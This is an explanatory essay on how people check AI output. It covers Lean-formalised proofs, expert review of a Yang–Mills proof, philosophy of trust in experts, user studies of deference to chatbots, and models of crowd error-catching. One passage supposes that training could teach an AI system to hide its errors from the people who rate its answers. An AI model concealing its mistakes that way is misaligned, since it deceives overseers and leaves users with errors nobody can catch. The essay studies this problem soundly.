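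The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code. According to Xena's post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Lean accepts the proof, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. Acceptance would be weak evidence for a statement that an error might make easier to prove.

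Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. Xena's post counts about 38 such cases among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, or 13%. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, a smaller result in the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw the code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

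Announcements in ordinary language can also overstate what was proved. OpenAI first told reporters that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published paper and Lean code made a narrower claim than the announcement. The narrower theorem can be entirely correct, but Lean doesn't check whether it matches the announcement.

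Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. It warns readers that although Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, people still need to verify that the formal statements are faithful to the papers.

### What five experts had to judge about Yang–Mills theory

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had produced such a proof. There was a version in Lean, and *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) says that a 1,147-page version would follow later.

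Stating this theorem in Lean is difficult. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an entry in the Lean software registry Reservoir, describes an earlier attempt by other people. The formal statement in that attempt did not tie the mathematical objects closely enough to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, so a toy model in two dimensions could satisfy it. A proof about the toy model could have passed Lean's check without establishing anything about the strong nuclear force.

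The problem also arises when people write their own definitions. In *New Member*, a post on a Lean forum, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of code as a proof about Yang–Mills theory. Washburn, who was outside academia, had based the code on his own axiomatic framework. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from such a framework, but physicists have to judge whether the framework describes their theory.

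OpenAI sent its proof to five experts, Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had to check whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal one. They did not need to go through the proof line by line, because Lean had done so.

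They wrote in their report of 25 November that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests. The submission passed them, so the claim was correct, but Lean's approval of the original theorem had not been enough to show it.

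The experts also found that the work did not properly credit the earlier research it relied on. No proof checker tests for this, and only someone who knows the field's literature would notice it.

The whole review took about a month, even though a computer had already settled whether the proof was valid. Few people are qualified to do such a review, and there will likely be fewer as AI systems move into more specialised mathematics. Everyone else can rerun the Lean proof on a computer, but has to trust the experts about what it proves. Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material on the same day as their report, marked it as unassessed and noted the problems they already knew about.

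## What non-experts judge by when they cannot judge the content

Most people who heard that five experts had approved OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could not have checked the proof or the experts' report. They could only decide whether to trust the experts. Philosophers have long asked when such trust is reasonable, and their answers help explain what happens when people rely on AI.

### Hardwig's case for trusting experts

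In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that relying on an expert can be rational even for someone who could never follow the expert's reasons. Hardwig, a philosopher who had struggled with freshman calculus, believed that relativity physics is correct but could not read the books that support it. He did not have the physicists' evidence, only good reasons to think they had done the work needed to get it. Hardwig argues that such reasons are enough, because otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

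Hardwig accepts the argument's uncomfortable consequence that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". On this view, patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on their illness, because their conclusions would rest on cruder evidence than the doctor's.

Laypeople have difficulty finding the expert. Hardwig concedes that their questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would usually have to know what doctors know to confirm it. The patient can ask other doctors, but then has to trust them too. Someone who has no way to find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to them.

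Hardwig's argument doesn't automatically apply to chatbots. For him, an expert on a question is someone who has made a sustained inquiry into it, and a medical degree is some evidence of that. A chatbot answers questions on almost every subject, so its users need some other reason to think it is reliable on the subject they are asking about.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that a layperson's trust need not be as blind as Hardwig suggests. If a stranger makes a sophisticated mathematical claim, a listener who doesn't understand the mathematics can still take into account whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child.

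Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who contradict each other, such as two surgeons who disagree about whether a patient needs a knee operation.

| Kind of evidence | What the patient might learn | How it could mislead about an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments offered | One surgeon answers the other's objections better | An AI system can argue fluently for a wrong answer |
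| Agreement among experts | Four other surgeons advise against operating | Several AI systems may share one error |
| Appraisal by other experts | One surgeon has a specialist qualification | The appraisal may cover a different subject |
| Interests and biases | One surgeon earns more by operating | Training may favour answers that people like |
| Track record | One surgeon's patients usually recover | An average says little about one question |

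A human expert has to put some effort into making an argument, and a bad one may damage their reputation. An AI system can produce a fluent argument with almost no effort, so the existence of one is weak evidence that it is correct.

Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. If a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this isn't always true. The followers may have had good reasons for choosing that guru, and their agreement would then be some evidence that the guru is reliable.

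Chatbots can agree because they rely on the same sources. One question in *The Decision to Verify* was which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many sources wrongly give elephants as the first. If three chatbots search the web and all answer elephants, they may be repeating a popular mistake.

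AI systems don't always make the same mistake. When researchers asked which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian film *Like a Cat on a Highway*, ChatGPT-5.5 answered a scooter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 a Toyota Auris, and Step 3.5 Flash a Fiat 500, while Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that she doesn't have a car. The right answer is a Toyota Aygo. Someone who asked all four would have good reason to doubt them, even without knowing anything about the film.

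Asking a second AI system may help, but the evidence is weak. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a given participant was no more accurate on questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. People who seek second opinions may already be better at this kind of task.

A track record is often the most useful of the five, because a novice can sometimes check it without understanding the field. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. AI systems also have unusually well-documented records, since many organisations test them. But an average score can hide large differences between questions. For example, ChatGPT had a perfect record on long-settled Indian contract law, but not on the area that an amendment had changed. A user who doesn't know about the amendment can't tell which record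 applies to their question.

In some fields, novices can't identify experts by checking their results. C. Thi Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020). Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car, but there is no comparable test of moral judgment or artistic taste. Recognising an expert in these fields takes the abilities that novices lack. People with poor moral judgment may therefore choose poor advisers, whose advice makes their judgment worse.

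A milder version of this problem affects Goldman's other criteria. A patient needs to know some medicine to tell whether a surgeon has answered an objection or only seemed to. The criteria probably work best for people who already know a little about the field.

### Length and confident wording

People who can't assess an explanation may go by how it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first showed 122 people in the United States 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from older AI models, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions, and a third saw trivia questions.

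The researchers measured how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.3 to 0.4.

The AI models' explanations conveyed less about their errors than did the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. The researchers could read these probabilities, but participants could not. By the same measure, the probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, a d′ of about 1.

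In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and wording. They trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, and when it began "I am sure" instead of "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest version, with about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

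The extra length did not help participants judge the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They evidently treated length as a sign of quality, although length did not indicate whether an answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated explanations whose wording reflected the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In everyday life, a sign that an answer is doubtful could prompt someone to look it up.

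### Warmth and the decision to check

Friendliness can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions while seeing a chatbot's answer to each, three of them right and three wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

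Participants could check anything they liked, using a button that opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Most people were consistent across the six questions, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Neither the chatbot's accuracy nor its warmth made a detectable difference to whether people checked.

Warmth did affect which answer people chose. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. The researchers stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

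Participants missed these errors partly through lack of vigilance, since all of them had a search engine and many chose not to use it. But checking did not always help, and participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate overall. One question asked which country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and when. Many sources point to Estonia in 2000, but the researchers counted France in 2009 as correct, because Estonia's law had not described access as a human right. To choose between the sources, a reader has to notice that legal distinction, which for many people takes competence as well as vigilance.

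The participants may not be typical. Many people left the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the pages they visited.

### When deferring beats checking

People judge AI answers so poorly that they may do better not to judge them at all. Hardwig argued that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than a layperson's. If an AI system has a good record in a field, a non-expert who overrules it will usually make the answer worse.

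In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants given exam questions estimated whether the AI was right and then chose their own answer. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

The AI was right on about half of all the exam questions but on only 39% of those where participants overruled it, so they had some sense of where it was weak. For every 100 answers they changed, they gave up 39 right ones and gained 33. That was a net loss, though better than the roughly 20 they would have gained by picking at random from the three remaining options. These models were weak by current standards, and a more accurate system would leave users fewer errors to correct and more right answers to replace with wrong ones.

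The argument is a good one for someone who has to choose between the AI's answer and their own guess. But they should look at the AI's record on similar questions, if there is one, rather than its average across all subjects.

However, people often have other options. A patient who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can see a doctor instead of coming up with their own. People also shouldn't defer to the chatbot on things they know better, such as which drugs they are taking. And an answer may be more accurate than a non-expert's judgment but still not accurate enough to act on, for example when a mistake could be fatal.

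### Advice that was wrong by design

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro chose questions that people would get wrong if they deferred to the AI. Across five experiments, they asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Descriptions of such details are rare online, and the AI system they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered the questions incorrectly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

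In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for the AI's advice declined 3%. In the unpaid groups of the experiments that measured accuracy, people answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. In one experiment that also asked about confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Even when the advice appeared automatically, unpaid participants declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

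In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for "I don't know".

| Participants who could ask the AI | Unpaid | Paid | Paid, with a reminder at every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they asked for advice (of 6) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| Answered "I don't know" | 1% | 2% | 8% |

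The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which unpaid participants asked for advice on 5.3 questions, got 11% right and declined 2%. In both experiments, money made people rely on the AI less and answer more accurately. But even with reminders, they declined far fewer questions than paid participants without AI, who declined 41%. The results in the middle column imply an average loss of about 6 cents per question, while declining every question would have lost nothing.

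These results show both kinds of limit. People with AI got about 18 fewer questions right per 100 than people without it, so the AI's advice must have replaced many right answers they remembered or could have worked out, which is a vigilance limit. On most of the other questions, people probably didn't know the detail, so they couldn't have recognised the AI's error from memory. They could still have noticed that they didn't know, as many people without AI did.

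Participants may have been sensible to defer to the advice, though the researchers argue that they can't have been, because it was usually wrong. Participants didn't know it was usually wrong and got no feedback that would have taught them so. Someone who has found chatbots reliable may reasonably expect them to know the colour of a football shirt. The researchers also selected the questions to make deferring fail, so its failure on them doesn't show that it is a bad policy in general.

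Such experiments can show how people react to a wrong answer, but not how often they end up with one. Participants also saw too few right answers to measure discrimination, meaning whether they treated right answers differently from wrong ones. Even for these films, the choice of AI system matters. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the questions correctly, and all three correctly said that Asenath in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a cat named Akia. *The Decision to Verify* reports similar trouble finding suitable questions. Its researchers had planned to use ones that earlier AI models had failed, but found that current models could answer most of them.

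### Puzzles that many people could solve

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives a fairer picture because its experiment included both right and wrong advice. Participants were given puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

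Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. The first study tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often that happened, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

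The same figures support deferring to the chatbot. With advice that was right about half the time, people solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those who worked alone. If they used a different chatbot the same way, it would raise their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

The third study offered half of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants got much better at telling the chatbot's correct advice from its incorrect advice, if rejecting advice counts as flagging it as wrong.

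| When participants consulted the chatbot | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

This result suggests that people were limited by how vigilant they were, because they rejected more wrong advice and less right advice without being taught how to solve the puzzles. The feedback also showed them that the chatbot could be wrong, which money alone would not have done. The study combined money and feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice.

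A 30-second time limit made people less likely to correct the chatbot's errors. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time. With the time limit, they did so 6.2% of the time.

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were better at resisting wrong advice. In an earlier experiment, enjoying thinking hard did not help readers judge slightly wrong answers to general questions. The difference makes sense, because a person can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking but can't work out an unfamiliar fact that way.

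Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these studies as evidence that AI has created a third mode of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. The results don't depend on that theory. People might follow a confident human tutor just as readily, but no group in the studies received human advice.

### Why people misjudge their own checking

People can't count the errors they fail to notice, so researchers compare how confident people are with how often they are right.

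| Task | Help | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details | None | 30 | 28% |
| Film details | AI, nearly always wrong | 76 | 10% |
| Puzzles | None | 65 | 46% |
| Puzzles | AI, wrong about half the time | 77 | About 51% |

The film figures come from the unpaid groups in the experiment that measured confidence, and the puzzle figures come from Shaw and Nave's first study. A confidence rating of 30 doesn't necessarily mean someone expects to be right 30% of the time, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. But the gap for people who had the AI's advice about films is far too large to explain that way.

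People who answered the film questions alone seem to have had a realistic sense of how little they knew. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study seem to have had one too. They estimated that they would get between 30% and 45% of the exam questions right on their own, depending on the subject, and earlier research had found that untrained people get about 35% right on similar questions. But they overestimated how often the AI's answers were right. They misjudged how much an explanation could tell them more than they misjudged their own knowledge.

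A plausible reason is that people confuse what they can find with what they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites earlier experiments in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things themselves. A chatbot may strengthen this effect because it gives one definite answer, while a search might return several conflicting ones.

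The puzzles are different because people were overconfident about them even without AI. The tempting answer feels right, so people don't think to check it. When a chatbot gives the same answer, it seems to confirm what they already thought.

Feeling knowledgeable doesn't reliably help people judge AI answers. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% with those who rated it lower. The self-rated experts scored 0.60 at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones and the others scored 0.58, but the difference was not significant. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They may have recognised names in the answer, such as a well-known investment firm's, without knowing whether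 the claim was true.

People also misjudge which questions an AI system is likely to get wrong. When participants in that study thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, they were much more likely to reject its answer. They caught more of its wrong answers this way but also rejected more of its correct ones, and overall they were slightly less accurate on those questions.

Feedback could correct these misjudgments, but users seldom get it. A person who accepts a wrong answer about a film may never see the film again, and the harm from bad medical advice often stays hidden. Shaw and Nave's first study gave participants no feedback, and those who received wrong advice on more puzzles were not significantly less confident at the end.

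## How the number of people able to check falls as AI improves

A person who misses an error may come to no harm if somebody else catches it first. Popular AI systems have so many users that someone should notice and report almost any mistake, provided enough users know enough to recognize it. That number probably falls as AI systems stop making mistakes that are easy to spot.

### A simple model of who can catch an error

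The model below is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose competence in a field follows a bell curve, and every error has a difficulty on the same scale. A person can catch an error only if their competence exceeds its difficulty. Suppose also that 1,000 users see the same error, a tenth of them look closely, and a fifth of those who catch it report it.

| Difficulty (standard deviations above average competence) | People able to catch the error | Expected reports from 1,000 users | Users needed for one expected report |
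|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 16% | 3.2 | 315 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.46 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.03 | 37,000 |

Raising an error's difficulty from 0 to 1 cuts the expected number of reports by about two thirds, and raising it from 2 to 3 cuts the number by 94%. So if the remaining errors got harder by the same amount each time AI improved, each improvement would remove a larger share of the remaining checkers than the one before.

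More vigilance would not fully offset a large rise in difficulty. If all 1,000 users looked closely and everyone who caught the error reported it, there would be 50 times as many reports. But a rise in difficulty from one standard deviation to three would divide the number of reports by almost 120.

The model is based on the assumption that better AI systems make errors that are harder to catch. This is plausible because a system with more knowledge should avoid mistakes that contradict that knowledge. A worse possibility is that training teaches a system to hide its errors from the people who rate its answers. But the evidence that errors are getting harder to catch so far covers only a few kinds, such as invented references, and capable systems still make some mistakes that anyone could see.

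The assumption that 1,000 people see the same error is also optimistic. Many people may read the same summary above Google's search results, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the same model and got different advice, only the one who received the dangerous reply could have reported it.

Users are also not a random sample of the population, since people mostly ask about things they don't know. If the average user is half a standard deviation below the population average, only 0.6% of users can catch an error of difficulty 2, compared with 2.3% of the population. Among specialists whose average is two standard deviations above the population's, half can catch it. Two of these specialists would therefore include, on average, as many people able to catch the error as about 44 random members of the public.

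### Whether a crowd can replace an expert

A single competent report of an error can be enough if somebody can recognise that the report is right. One user can refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime by pointing out that n = 40 gives 41 × 41, which anyone can check. A report that a court case doesn't support an argument is much harder to confirm, since whoever receives it has to understand the case.

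That person also has to find the correct report among the mistaken ones. For the error of difficulty 2, 100 of the 1,000 users look closely, and only about two of them can see the real mistake. If a fifth of the other 98 object to something else in the answer, and a fifth of those send a report, the company receives between eight and nine mistaken reports for every correct one.

The free data-transfer program cURL relies on outsiders to report security flaws. In 2025, AI generated about 20% of the reports, and only about 5% of all reports were valid, according to figures from cURL's maintainer cited in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026). The maintainer considered ending the cash rewards for reports.

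Voting does not require anyone to recognise the expert, but its reliability depends on how often the voters are right. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that as a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
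|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 2% |

If three voters are each right 40% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 28.8%. The majority is therefore right about 35% of the time. In a group of 101, the share of right votes is usually close to 40%, so it seldom passes half.

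A few people who know the answer can decide a majority vote if everyone else's mistakes cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether an answer contains an error, 23 of them can see the error, and the other 977 guess at random with even odds. The majority is right about 76% of the time. But if each of the 977 has only a 45% chance of voting that there is an error, the majority is right less than 1% of the time. A subtle error makes an answer look correct, so most people who can't see the error vote that there isn't one.

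Participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged solutions to engineering problems and flagged about 47% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones. A majority of 101 independent people like them would flag a wrong answer only about 27% of the time. But a majority vote ignores some of the information in the flags. If every wrong answer drew flags from 47% of people and every right one from 39%, someone could ask 1,000 people, treat any answer flagged by more than 43% of them as suspect, and sort the answers almost perfectly.

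Real answers vary too much for that, and a wrong answer that repeats a popular misconception can convince more people than the right one. Asking more people then only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Shared misconceptions also break the assumption that voters are independent. Suppose everyone knows the truth about 60% of questions and holds the same false belief about the rest. Each person is right 60% of the time, and so is the majority verdict, however many people vote. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals. If three voters were each right 75.1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority verdict would be right about 84% of the time, so the participants probably tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

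### Rarer errors and mistaken flags

As AI improves, a reader becomes less useful even if their ability stays the same. This is true of the reader from the earlier example, who flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

| | 10 wrong answers in 100 | 1 wrong answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 6 | 0.6 |
| Mistaken flags | 18 | 19.8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 3% |
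| Mistaken flags per error caught | 3 | 33 |

When only one answer in 100 is wrong, checking is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 33 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. For a quarter of the flags to be correct again at the same hit rate, the reader would have to cut the false alarm rate from 20% to below 2%. That requires a d′ of about 2.4, more than twice the original 1.1.

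Readers may well get worse at catching errors as AI improves. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, Naito (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those errors. Bottoms and colleagues similarly found that people catch more false details in trivia questions when such details are common.

Checking less may be sensible as AI improves. Suppose a check costs $20 of an expert's time and catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check saves $60 on average. If 1% are wrong, it saves $6, which is less than the check costs, so a company that wants to save money will stop checking. If each uncaught error cost $10,000 instead, a check would still save $60 on average at the 1% error rate, and the company would have reason to continue.

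Cao models a related choice by people who evaluate work, such as journal editors. In the model, they stop inspecting work closely when the expected benefit doesn't justify the effort. Cao argues that people still check work in clinical medicine because mistakes can harm patients, and in law because courts punish people who file fake citations. The many lawyers in Charlotin's database show that the threat of punishment doesn't always ensure that citations get checked.

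### Specialists and skilled non-experts on science questions

Specialists can do much better than other capable people on hard science questions. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a multiple-choice science test for AI that they described as "Google-proof" because a search engine gives little help with it. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% despite having web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

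A short search is enough to check advice about pancreatic cancer and butter, but it evidently can't replace training on questions like those in GPQA. However, GPQA tests whether people can answer a question, not whether they can catch an error in someone else's answer. Someone who can't find the answer might still notice a flaw in an explanation, or might be persuaded by a wrong one.

AI systems have since outscored the specialists. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, compared with 70% for experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions. Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the test on new models because scores have so little room to rise. The size of the gap between experts and AI is approximate because their scores may come from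 different selections of questions.

Scores this high make it harder for a specialist to check the AI's work. Suppose a specialist answers 70% of questions correctly, an AI system answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, the AI is right about eight times out of nine, so the specialist can't improve on the AI's answers just by rejecting those that differ from their own. To be a capable checker, whose judgment beats both chance and simply accepting the output, the specialist has to find what is wrong with the AI's answer.

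### Doctors who gave up correct answers

People who know the right answer can also give it up after seeing an AI's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system, and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own.

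With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. But in 48 cases, CORA offered a wrong answer to a doctor who had started with the right one.

| How the doctor judged the cited passages | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 25 | 92% |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 35% |

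Every CORA answer in the study carried citations, so there is no comparison with uncited answers. The figures also don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

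On 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them judged that a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Following the better-supported answers therefore worked well on average but failed on the few wrong answers that also looked well supported. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

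The threshold model leaves this out. It would count the doctors who started with the right answer as able to catch CORA's error, yet they switched to CORA's answer in 15 of the 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation. Some may have guessed the right answer and had little reason to defend it. If guessing doesn't explain the switches, the model overstates how many people will catch an error that comes with a convincing source. Citations improve AI systems because readers can check them, but they may also make the remaining errors more persuasive.

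### When experts disagree with each other

For some questions, even specialists have no known correct answer to check against. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

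Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, and discussion alone did not raise this figure. Agreement reached 68% when the researchers were strongly confident in their judgments after talking. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers agreed with these verdicts 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gave 83% but covered only 50 of the comparisons.

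The 77% measures how often experts agree with another expert, not how often they are right. Two experts who are each right 87% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree about 77% of the time. But two experts with the same mistaken idea would also agree. On the unselected comparisons, where agreement was 53%, each expert would be right about 62% of the time if their mistakes were independent and one proposal really was better.

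Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or more knowledge could fix these problems. In 23%, they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new situations, and in another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A more knowledgeable colleague would not necessarily resolve those.

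The researchers may have been short of time too. A commenter on an online post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the selected verdicts 60% of the time, and most of the other models did about as well as chance.

An organisation cannot simply hire the best judges to check proposals like these, because it has no reliable test for finding them. The threshold model assumes that some people clearly see the error, but for these proposals it is uncertain how many such people exist or whether anyone would recognise them.

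### Too much output for the available checkers

Checking an answer takes time as well as expertise. Five experts needed about a month to review OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, even though Lean had already checked its logic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that checking will become the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. In its theoretical model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, so a growing share of the work is cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

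Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since people can judge the results in seconds. They also expect companies to use unchecked output when checking is expensive, because the companies keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

Reviewers' workload is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. Naito calculates that if this workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, but workloads can rise suddenly. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

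Overworked reviewers may still approve flawed work. Naito cites research in which patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Cao gives the example of ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, where investigators examined 300 submissions and found that at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers could have looked up the references, so they were not vigilant enough, and the number of papers probably made this worse.

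### Whether reliance on AI stops new experts from forming

Catalini and colleagues add that fewer people will be able to check AI's work. Junior staff learn to judge work partly by doing its routine parts. A company that gives those parts to AI saves money now but trains fewer people who could check AI later, which the economists call the "Missing Junior Loop". Experienced staff may meanwhile turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

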